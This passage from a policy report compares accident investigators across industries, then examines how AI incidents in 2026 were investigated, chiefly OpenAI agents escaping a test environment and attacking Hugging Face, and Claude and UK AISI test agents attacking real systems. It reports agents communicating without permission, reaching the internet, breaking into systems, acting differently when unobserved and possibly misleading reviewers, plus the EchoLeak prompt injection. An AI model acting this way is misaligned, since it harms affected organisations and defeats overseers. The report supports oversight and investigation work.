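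Disagreement about causes is harder to overcome. Investigators can test a valve or simulate a flight, but they can't rerun the 2008 crisis with different interest rates. Lo reviewed 21 books on the crisis in 2012 and found that they did not produce a single account. The commission split partly because party leaders had picked its members. A permanent professional staff would probably have agreed on more of the facts, such as who had lent what to whom and what the regulators knew, but it might have had less success agreeing on why house prices rose so far.

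People also disagree about what a financial accident is. A hedge fund's collapse may point to a wider problem in the financial system, or the fund may simply have made a bad bet. Congress has settled the question only for banks. Since 1991, the law has required that when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a threshold amount, the regulator's inspector general must find out why the bank failed and how well the regulator supervised it. The Fed's inspector general did this for Silicon Valley Bank, but the chair of the Fed appoints that inspector general.

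### Thirteen delays and two missing starting dates

The table measures each delay from first public use and gives the number of years in brackets. The separation date for US transport is 1975, when the NTSB left the Department of Transportation. Computer security has no useful date of first use, so the count starts with the Morris worm of 1988. Chemical manufacturing and banking are too old for a starting date to mean much.

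| Sector | First public use | First official investigator | Separate from regulator | Disaster behind the separation or the latest attempt | Compulsory powers | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factory boilers | About 1800 | 1882 (about 80) | 1882 (about 80) | Batley and other explosions | Yes | Safety regulator now investigates |
| US steamboats | 1807 | 1852 (45) | 1975 (168) | None | Yes | NTSB, with the Coast Guard |
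| British ships | 1812 | 1850s (about 40) | 1989 (177) | *Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1987 | Yes | Active |
| British railways | 1830 | 1840 (10) | 2005 (175) | Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | Yes | Active |
| US railways | About 1830 | 1910 (about 80) | 1975 (about 145) | None | Yes | NTSB |
| US cars | 1890s | 1967 (about 70) | 1975 (about 80) | None | Yes | NTSB, very few crashes |
| US airlines | 1914 | 1926 (12) | 1975 (61) | None | Yes | NTSB |
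| British airlines | 1919 | 1922 (3) | 1972 (53) | None | Yes | Active |
| English healthcare | 1948 | 2017 (69) | 2023 (75) | Stafford Hospital, late 2000s | Yes | HSSIB, after a failed attempt to abolish it |
| US nuclear power | 1957 | 1954 (none) | Never | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Regulator only | No separate body |
| US computer security | 1988 | 2022 (34) | Never | SolarWinds, 2020 | No | No members |
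| Dutch computer security | 1988 | 2005 (17) | 2005 (17) | Enschede and Volendam | Yes | Active |
| US self-driving vehicles | 2017 | 2017 (0) | 2017 (0) | None | Yes | NTSB, selected crashes |
| US chemical plants | No clear date | 1971 | 1998 | Bhopal, 1984 | Yes | CSB, two of five seats filled |
| US finance | No clear date | 1991, failed banks only | Never | Crisis of 2008 | Temporary commission only | No separate body |

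How long a sector took to get an accident investigator depends heavily on the end point chosen. British railways got an official investigator after 10 years, among the quickest of the sectors, but an independent one only after 175, among the slowest. Counting to 1871, when the inspectors gained clear legal authority over accidents, gives 41 years. Nuclear power had an official investigator from the start, because the 1954 law that opened the industry to private companies also let the regulator investigate them. It still has no independent investigator after 69 years.

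The separation dates vary much less than the delays. Apart from the boiler engineers, whose separation was largely accidental, every separate investigator in the table became independent of its regulator in 1972 or later. The delay was longest for ships mainly because steamships are an old technology. Governments seem to have accepted the idea of a separate investigator in the last third of the twentieth century and then applied it to one sector after another, often by copying existing investigators. Congress modeled the CSB on the NTSB, Lord Cullen pointed to the air and marine investigators when he recommended one for railways, and a former head of Britain's air investigators set up the one for hospitals. The delay could therefore be much shorter for a technology invented after the idea caught on, which makes 175 years a poor forecast for new technologies.

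Counting from the disaster avoids this problem. Britain had a separate marine investigator about two years after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized and a rail investigator six years after Ladbroke Grove. The Netherlands took about five years to set one up after the Enschede explosion, and the United States took 13 after Bhopal. But this count leaves out the many disasters that led to no investigator.

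### What might explain the differences

Many deaths in one place seem to make a government more likely to set up an independent investigator. The *Herald*, Ladbroke Grove and Bhopal disasters were each followed by one, while Three Mile Island and the financial crisis, which killed nobody directly, were not. Road crashes and medical errors kill far more people, but one or two at a time, and those fields had to wait longer for an investigator. There are exceptions, however. The *Titanic* killed about 1,500 people, but Britain took another 77 years to separate its marine investigators from the regulator. Thousands of steamboat deaths led to an inspection service that also investigated the crews of the boats it inspected. Self-driving shuttles had an investigator before they had killed anyone. A disaster can give a government a reason to act quickly, but it does not determine what the government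 does.

A regulator's share of the blame for a disaster should matter more, since it is the main reason for wanting a separate investigator. Senator Cutting's death in 1935 and Ladbroke Grove both support this. Yet the *Titanic*, Three Mile Island and the crisis of 2008 all embarrassed regulators, and none led to a separate investigator. Governments can respond to a bad regulator by changing its rules, its managers or its name, which may satisfy the public just as well. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, a temporary commission found that Japan's regulator had been far too close to the industry. The government went further and replaced the regulator, but it did not set up a permanent investigator.

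Needing public trust gives an industry a reason to prevent accidents, but not necessarily a reason to let outsiders publish what caused them. Kato and colleagues observed that an airline with a bad safety record can lose passengers to a rival, while most power companies were monopolies whose customers had nowhere else to go. That may help explain why airlines cooperate with investigators. But nuclear companies needed public trust at least as badly, because organized opponents wanted to close them down, and this pushed them toward a private institute instead. Kato and colleagues also listed the risk that public disagreement between the NRC and a separate board would damage confidence in nuclear regulation.

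International operation is an even weaker explanation for why some sectors have independent investigators. Annex 13 sets the common rules countries need when an American-built airplane crashes in Korea, but it did not require an investigator independent of the regulator until 2016. Ships have crossed borders for far longer than airplanes, yet British shipping went without such an investigator for far longer than British aviation did. Finance still has none, although money crosses borders more easily than ships or airplanes.

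Agreement on what counts as an accident explains more of the difference between sectors. Everyone can recognize a plane crash, so a law can require someone to investigate it. The CSB spent years in court over whether a drilling rig was a "stationary source", the NRC was slow to recognize the Hatch leak as important, and in finance people disagree about nearly everything short of a bank failure. Healthcare is a partial exception. Doctors often disagree about whether an error caused a death, but the sector still has an investigator, HSSIB, which chooses which incidents to study. So when the definition of an accident is vague, a law can't require every accident to be investigated, but an investigator can still work if it is free to choose its cases.

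Opposition from incumbents has delayed some independent investigators. Bartrip found that the Manchester boiler association held back official action in Britain, and pilots, manufacturers and airlines persuaded the US Commerce Department to stop publishing its findings on crashes. In nuclear power, the clearest opposition came from the regulator, the NRC. Power companies complained to Kato and colleagues about overlapping and adversarial NRC investigations, so some of them might have gained from a single neutral investigation. Incumbents do not always object. The chemical industry's trade association has lobbied to save the CSB, and England's healthcare regulator warned MPs about a plan that would have enlarged the regulator itself.

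Nuclear power and finance also both had other bodies already doing part of the job. Nuclear power had INPO and the NRC's teams, and finance had the commission, the inspectors general and a new council of regulators. Each substitute was quicker to set up than a new agency, and each let opponents argue that a new agency would duplicate it. However, English hospitals also had their own investigations, and England still created HSSIB.

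None of this can prove what causes governments to create an independent investigator. Fifteen rows are very few for testing seven explanations, and they represent fewer than 15 separate decisions, because one Act of Congress accounts for four of the separation dates. The selection is also lopsided, because people who write about accident investigators tend to start with the industries that have them. In 1985, Kato and colleagues looked at other federal agencies and found no independent investigator for workplaces, food and drugs, consumer products or agriculture. Most of those sectors have had deadly accidents and negligent officials too. A fair test would include them, and the usual outcome would then be no separate investigator.

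### Does independent investigation reduce accidents?

The evidence that independent investigators make transport safer is encouraging but thin. Vascik, Oye and McCray (2014), in *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation*, suggest that the NTSB contributed to the fall in airline accidents and deaths by making regulators keep revising their standards. Fielding and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument for transport generally. Flying has become much safer since the NTSB was founded in 1967, but it was already getting safer before then, and the decades since have also brought better engines, flight simulators, and instruments that warn pilots of mountains and other airplanes. The NTSB recommended some of these improvements, but engineers would have developed many of them without it.

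The record on a single hazard is more convincing than the total. Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an airplane into the ground, killed more than 500 people on US airliners between the mid-1960s and 1985. The NTSB investigated those crashes and pressed for better detection and training. The FAA required both after a crash at Dallas in 1985, and the last fatal wind shear crash of a US airliner was in 1994. Much of the underlying science, however, came from Theodore Fujita, a meteorologist whom an airline had hired, and it is hard to say how much later the remedy would have come without the board.

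Outside aviation, there is less evidence that independent investigators reduce accidents. American steamboat explosions fell after 1852, but probably more because of pressure tests than because of investigators, who were not independent. HSSIB's claim to be saving 300 lives a year is stronger than its own annual report supports. The CSB and the Dutch board have produced respected reports, but the effect of those reports on accident rates is hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

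American nuclear power is some evidence against the view that an independent investigator is essential. The typical reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, with no separate investigator. INPO's private inspections and the NRC's tougher rules probably contributed to the decline. That system still missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, but aviation's system, which includes an independent investigator, also missed the danger from helicopters over Washington.

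Comparing two similar boards might help show which features matter. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, compared the NTSB with the CSB and asked what made one successful and how the other faltered. Their legal powers are much alike, so money, political support and the type of industry are more likely explanations for the difference. European countries could also be compared, since they separated their air investigators from their regulators at different times. But fatal airline crashes are now so rare that a small country might need several decades of data to show any difference.

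Any such study would measure the regulator's performance as well as the investigator's. The FAA had not required the fix that the NTSB recommended for the DC-10's cargo door before the 1974 crash near Paris, so the crash would count against independent investigation in a table of accident rates, even though the investigators had been right.

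## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026: who investigated and on what terms

In July 2026, AI agents left the environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cyber Safety Review Board was the obvious American body to investigate, but it had no members. Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from the two companies and from three outside researchers whom OpenAI invited in.

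### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to look at its own agents, and a day later it found evidence connecting them to the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. It told Hugging Face and made the news public on July 21.

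The details came out in pieces over the next month. On July 23 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, deflected journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A few days later Hugging Face published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed.

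OpenAI described the incident at a security conference in early August and published its full report on August 26, the same day the outside researchers published theirs. The reports came five weeks after OpenAI's first statement, whereas the NTSB took about a year to investigate the Washington collision. Hugging Face's report included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report "notably less technical". OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents.

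### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done, starting, according to OpenAI (2026), in the early days of its response. The technical report says CrowdStrike was among the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's lawyers. This is normal for a company that may face lawsuits, but it can make the experts' work harder for anyone else to obtain. Cruise used a similar arrangement when it hired a law firm to examine what it had told regulators.

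The inquiry did reveal some embarrassing facts. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on July 5 led OpenAI to take the affected software offline, but the company resumed testing on July 7, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

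An accident investigator would want to know why the people who saw the warnings in May and June did not alarm the people who could stop the tests. The NTSB asked a similar question about the FAA's records of near misses over Washington. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July alert did not grasp how significant the agents' communication was. It also says that the company is still reviewing how it responded, a question OpenAI did not hand to outside investigators.

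### What the outside researchers could see

The three researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms in unusual detail.

They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 that covered seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the role of training, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR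 had asked for much more in a general proposal published a day earlier, including the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI also set the period the researchers could examine. It formally ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records they saw came from July 7 to 13. They could not examine how agents had begun communicating without permission in May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened on July 13. That makes sense for an account of the attack, but an investigation meant to prevent a recurrence usually has to start well before the accident.

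The researchers had expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) and asked for more. By the end of the first visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3 they proposed a broader set, but OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial extra time, and the work went ahead without it.

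During a second visit, the researchers picked messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Most of these agents were missing from the researchers' transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The researchers estimate that the final collection covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main communication channel that week.

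OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the missing records. But if the investigation had ended after two days as planned, it would have been based on less than a third of the relevant evidence, and the researchers would not have known how much was missing. They substantially rewrote their report after each return visit.

The three researchers spent six days on site and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or run the model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze them, even though Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. They found many errors in Sol's work and could not rule out that it had misled them, although they noticed no specific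 case of lying.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the researchers to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of successive drafts. The researchers made changes in response, but stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

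They also admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell what the report would have emphasized without that worry. Investigators with legal powers would not need to make such an admission.

The outside work changed the public account of the incident. OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Their evidence is fairly rough. It includes Sol's classification of 100 agents, which nobody had time to check closely, and most of those agents also seemed to want solutions or other agents' records. But the difference matters for prevention, because storing the solutions more securely would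 not have removed the main motive. The NTSB forbids companies taking part in its investigations from announcing causes early, as Tesla did. OpenAI had published its explanation eight days before the researchers arrived.

### A precedent or a self-audit

No law required OpenAI to admit outsiders or publish either report, although California and the EU make developers report some serious incidents to officials. The company let competent critics read unredacted records of its models' reasoning while its own inquiry was under way. It gave them free computing, which they valued at about $400,000, and they accepted no fee. METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent". A company that expected only punishment for such openness would probably withhold its records next time.

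Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, saw it very differently. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. He added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether METR and Redwood had known about the messages and whether OpenAI had refused them anything. The case was useful to Blumenthal because he has his own bill that would make independent audits compulsory.

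A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The comparison is fair because OpenAI controlled the investigation and let the investigators take part, which is the reverse of the NTSB's party system.

Blumenthal's description is slightly too harsh, because the formal period was longer than a week and OpenAI gave the researchers more data when they showed they needed it. But he is right about the main point, because OpenAI's terms excluded the questions that could embarrass its managers most, about ignored warnings and weak safeguards.

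### Requests for an independent inquiry

On July 31, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and dozens of other organizations asked Congress to investigate the incident and consider independent oversight of AI companies. Their letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), argued that voluntary commitments could neither compel participation nor guarantee an independent evaluation.

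A second coalition, led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, wrote to the Trump administration. It asked for an independent investigation, with outside auditors, into how the breach happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. The White House does not appear to have replied publicly.

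Members of Congress were more responsive, but they mostly sent letters. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on August 10. OpenAI replied three weeks later, largely referring him to material already published. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publication. He also listed unanswered questions, such as how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had told any government agency about the incident.

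In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Altman that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and asked him to answer 16 questions by October 1, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Cotra was due to speak at a private briefing for senators on September 16 (The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony two weeks later.

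A congressional inquiry can be useful. The Senate hearings on the 1935 Cutting crash exposed failings that the aviation bureau had not admitted. Congress can also subpoena documents that METR could only request. But senators have to find their own technical experts, and the outsiders who knew most about this incident had learned it on OpenAI's terms. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR.

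### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had its own incidents during security tests. A configuration error connected Claude to the open internet when it was supposed to be in a simulation, and Claude gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Anthropic first reviewed these incidents with its contractor Irregular, which was also conducting its own investigation. In its first disclosure, Anthropic said the two affected organizations it had reached had not noticed anything.

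In September Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. Anthropic says METR will have eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators.

These terms are better than OpenAI's in the two areas that had caused the most trouble, the time allowed and the dates covered. Eight weeks gives investigators time to notice missing records and request them, and earlier transcripts may show how a problem developed. METR presumably had more bargaining power after the criticism of OpenAI. But Anthropic still granted the access by contract, and another developer could refuse to sign one.

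### The AI Security Institute investigates its own test

On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its own security tests had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. It began investigating within an hour and published its findings on August 4, according to Cyber Daily. It found such actions in ten of the test's 122 runs.

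AISI had built the test, so it was both operator and investigator. Its *Incident Report* acknowledges that it ran the models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Its 35-page technical report listed five factors that may have contributed to the incident. Several were AISI's own choices, such as not explicitly telling the agents what they must not do online (Pinsent Masons).

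This was faster than OpenAI's inquiry and quite candid, perhaps because a public research body has no product to protect. But it still has to consider its reputation, and it needs AI companies to keep giving it access to their models. Anthropic said it would study the transcripts too, but it had built one of the models involved.

### How separate each investigator was

AISI was not separate from the operator. METR and Redwood were separate from the companies they investigated, and neither took payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face incident, but they depended on the companies for access. METR also has a continuing relationship with both companies. Its list of publications includes an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, released on June 26, about two weeks before the attack, and repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Thorough investigators might have to ask whether METR's earlier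 work had missed something, the same difficulty regulators face when they investigate accidents.

METR is outside government, so no minister can dismiss its staff or cut its budget, which are threats the CSB faces. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Ministers who want to attract AI companies to Britain could pressure it, though there is no sign that they did so here.

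None of the three investigators was a prosecutor or set out to decide liability. But a no-blame purpose gives witnesses little protection unless the law backs it. Anthropic can promise not to discipline an engineer for speaking openly to METR, but it cannot stop a court or a congressional committee from demanding METR's notes. The OpenAI employees who let the test continue on June 27 would have had good reason to consider that risk before explaining their decision to anyone.

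## What data an AI investigator would need

The researchers OpenAI invited could study only the records that OpenAI had kept and agreed to show them. Aviation investigators are better placed because the law specifies in advance what an airliner must record.

### The flight recorder

In 1954 David Warren, a chemist at an Australian government aviation laboratory, proposed recording cockpit voices. He had been helping to investigate crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. There was very little evidence, and he realized that a recording of the pilots' last minutes might have explained the crashes. By 1958 he had a prototype that stored four hours of speech along with instrument readings. Australian officials saw little use for it, and the pilots' union objected to having its members recorded at work. In June 1960 an airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29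 people aboard. The inquiry could not find the cause and recommended recorders, and Australia became the first country to require cockpit voice recorders.

The United States began requiring recorders for instrument data earlier, but it needed three attempts. In 1941 it ordered airlines to fit a simple recorder, then dropped the rule in 1944 because wartime shortages made the devices too hard to maintain. A second rule lasted from 1947 to 1948. The third took effect in July 1958 for large airliners that flew above 25,000 feet, and voice recorders became compulsory in the 1960s.

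The flight recorders of 1958 scratched five measurements onto metal foil: time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. A new American airliner must record at least 88, including the positions of the pilots' controls and of the surfaces they move, so investigators can compare what the crew commanded with what the airplane did.

Investigators needed a rule requiring airlines to record flights, as well as the right to see the recordings, because they could not subpoena data that nobody had collected. An airline had little reason to buy a recorder voluntarily, since it would pay for the equipment while other airlines got much of the benefit, and the recording might show that its own crew was at fault. Cloud companies had similar reasons not to keep the logs that investigators of the Microsoft intrusion lacked.

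The duty also has to specify how long recordings must be kept. When a door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time after landing. Congress ordered 25-hour recorders later that year.

### Seven layers of evidence

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident involving an agent into three groups to work out what an investigator would need to know. System factors are built into the agent, through its training, its standing instructions or the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had on that occasion. Cognitive errors are the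 points where the agent overlooked or misunderstood something, chose badly or carried out a plan badly. The term "cognitive errors" describes visible behavior and does not assume that a model thinks like a person.

The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The failure of Copilot's filters to block the email was a system factor, and the email itself was a contextual factor. The model had either failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request or recognized the difference and obeyed anyway. These two errors might need different fixes, but public information was not enough to determine which had occurred. An investigator would have needed the logs and the model's written reasoning to find out.

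The table divides the evidence into seven layers. It adds staff decisions because Ezell and colleagues list records about the agent and its tools but none about the people in charge.

| Record | Question it answers | Who holds it | How it may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs, including written reasoning | What did people ask for, and what did the model write? | Developer, sometimes the customer | Routine deletion, or a contract that forbids storage |
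| Actions and tool calls | What did the agent do? | Developer, and owners of the systems it touched | Someone wipes the test machine, or the agent deletes the log |
| Exact model version and settings | Which system acted, and can anyone run it again? | Developer | A newer version replaces it |
| System instructions | What standing orders did the model have? | Developer, or the company that built the product | Someone edits the text and keeps no old copy |
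| Monitoring alerts | Who could have known, and when? | Developer or testing contractor | Nobody collected or stored them |
| Training data and history | Why did the model tend to act this way? | Developer | Staff delete intermediate versions to save space |
| Staff decisions | Why did people start, continue or stop? | Developer and individual employees | Messages expire, people leave or forget |

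Investigators need every input the model received, because an instruction can come from a web page or an email as well as from a person. These inputs are some of the easiest records to lose. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored.

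Records of actions are more dependable because the party affected often has its own copy. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions during the attack on its systems, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator could check a developer's account against such a record, much as the NTSB can check Waymo's account against footage from a school bus camera. But the victim of an attack may not know whose agent carried it out. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy institute, recommends requiring more reliable ways to identify agents and specifying what data developers must preserve.

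Old versions of the system instructions can save an investigator a lot of work. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in Grok's instructions. An investigator could find such a change quickly by comparing the old and new instructions, but without them might spend weeks examining the training data.

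Training is much harder to examine. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become too flattering. Even OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem. An investigator would need at least a log of what changed in each version.

It can be unclear whether monitoring records exist. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was supposed to review them. The lawmakers say Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about unusual activity in those environments, and they repeated it in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

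To learn why OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of June 27, an investigator would need the staff's messages and interviews with them, preferably held before they have read the company's account of events. Logs of the model's behavior would not explain that decision. Some of the messages may be subject to legal privilege, a company's right to withhold communications with its lawyers.

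### Running the model again

The Decoder reports that METR's July 2026 proposal would let investigators run every model involved to see whether it behaved the same way in similar situations. They would also read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes. In the most thorough investigations, they would retrain the model without part of its training data to see how its behavior changed. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Retraining a large model would also be expensive, so investigators would probably have to test most theories on a smaller one.

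If the developer has kept the model and the transcript, investigators can come close to putting the same AI model back in the situation that led to an incident, with no memory of what happened next. Aviation investigators can put another pilot in a simulator, but they cannot put the same pilot back in the cockpit with no memory of the crash.

Anthropic investigated incidents from security tests that were supposed to be simulated by restarting a model partway through the transcript, changing the evidence it saw and watching what it did next. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It went ahead much less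 often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The two incidents looked alike from outside, but a clearer statement of what was off limits would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

An investigator would need to rerun a model many times and report how often it misbehaved, because the same model can act differently from the same starting point. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original good outcome may have been luck.

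The model may also recognize that a replica of the incident isn't real. In one of Anthropic's replicas, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models attacked only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about inferring from this how they would behave on the real internet.

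Investigators may also learn less than they hope from training data. Anthropic searched its own and found examples of the biased reasoning that had worried it, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. An outside investigator is unlikely to do better with the same data, but could still establish why the test machines had internet access, which is easier to fix than biased reasoning.

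### Evidence unlike a cockpit recording

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but investigators can easily read too much into this text. In July, based on what its models had written, Anthropic said they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but it had also written that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. When questioned afterward, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer.

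Human witnesses can also mislead investigators, as the safety operator did after the Uber crash in Tempe. Investigators discovered this by comparing her account with other records. Investigators of AI incidents can use the same method by comparing a model's reasoning with its actions and with reruns. They might also compare it with measurements of activity inside the model, although Anthropic describes its own results from such measurements as weak evidence.

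The volume of evidence also differs. A crashed airliner has two recorders, while Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search them and missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found an overlooked set that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. A request from outsiders had led the company to an incident its own search had missed, which is a good reason to let investigators choose the search terms.

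Logs from a product in public use also contain people's private conversations. Aviation has faced this problem on a smaller scale, and US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit audio, though the agency can release a transcript of the relevant parts. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest including redacted logs in an incident report and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask. But pilots know that they are being recorded in case of an accident, whereas someone asking a chatbot about an illness may assume the conversation won't be kept. An investigator should have to explain why it needs a particular user's records before it gets them. Privacy is less of an obstacle for incidents in testing, since those transcripts should contain few conversations with real users.

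Running a model requires its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model, so an investigator that collected them from several developers would be an obvious target for spies. It makes more sense to examine the model on the developer's premises, or through a secure connection that allows close study without copying. In October Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), partly because some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors.

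This gives an investigator access to the evidence but not the right to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about an accident, but it illustrates the problem. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An official investigator would also have to protect trade secrets, but it could decide for itself what counted as one.

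When investigators work on site, the company under investigation keeps the evidence. A sealed copy would reduce the risk of tampering. The developer would store the model, its settings and the test environment as they were at the time of the incident, and would give the investigator a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the files. Any change to the files would change the code, so the investigator could later confirm that it was examining the right model without ever holding the weights itself. The developer could still lose or delete the copy, so the law would have to make that an offence.

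### The American guidance of October 2026

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without authorization during training or testing. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyze evidence. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the agencies want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the AI agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs. The agencies also ask for a root cause analysis and a report afterward.

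A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. If the agent was following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, the agencies do not treat its actions as the primary cause. Classifying an event properly therefore requires a full record of what the model read.

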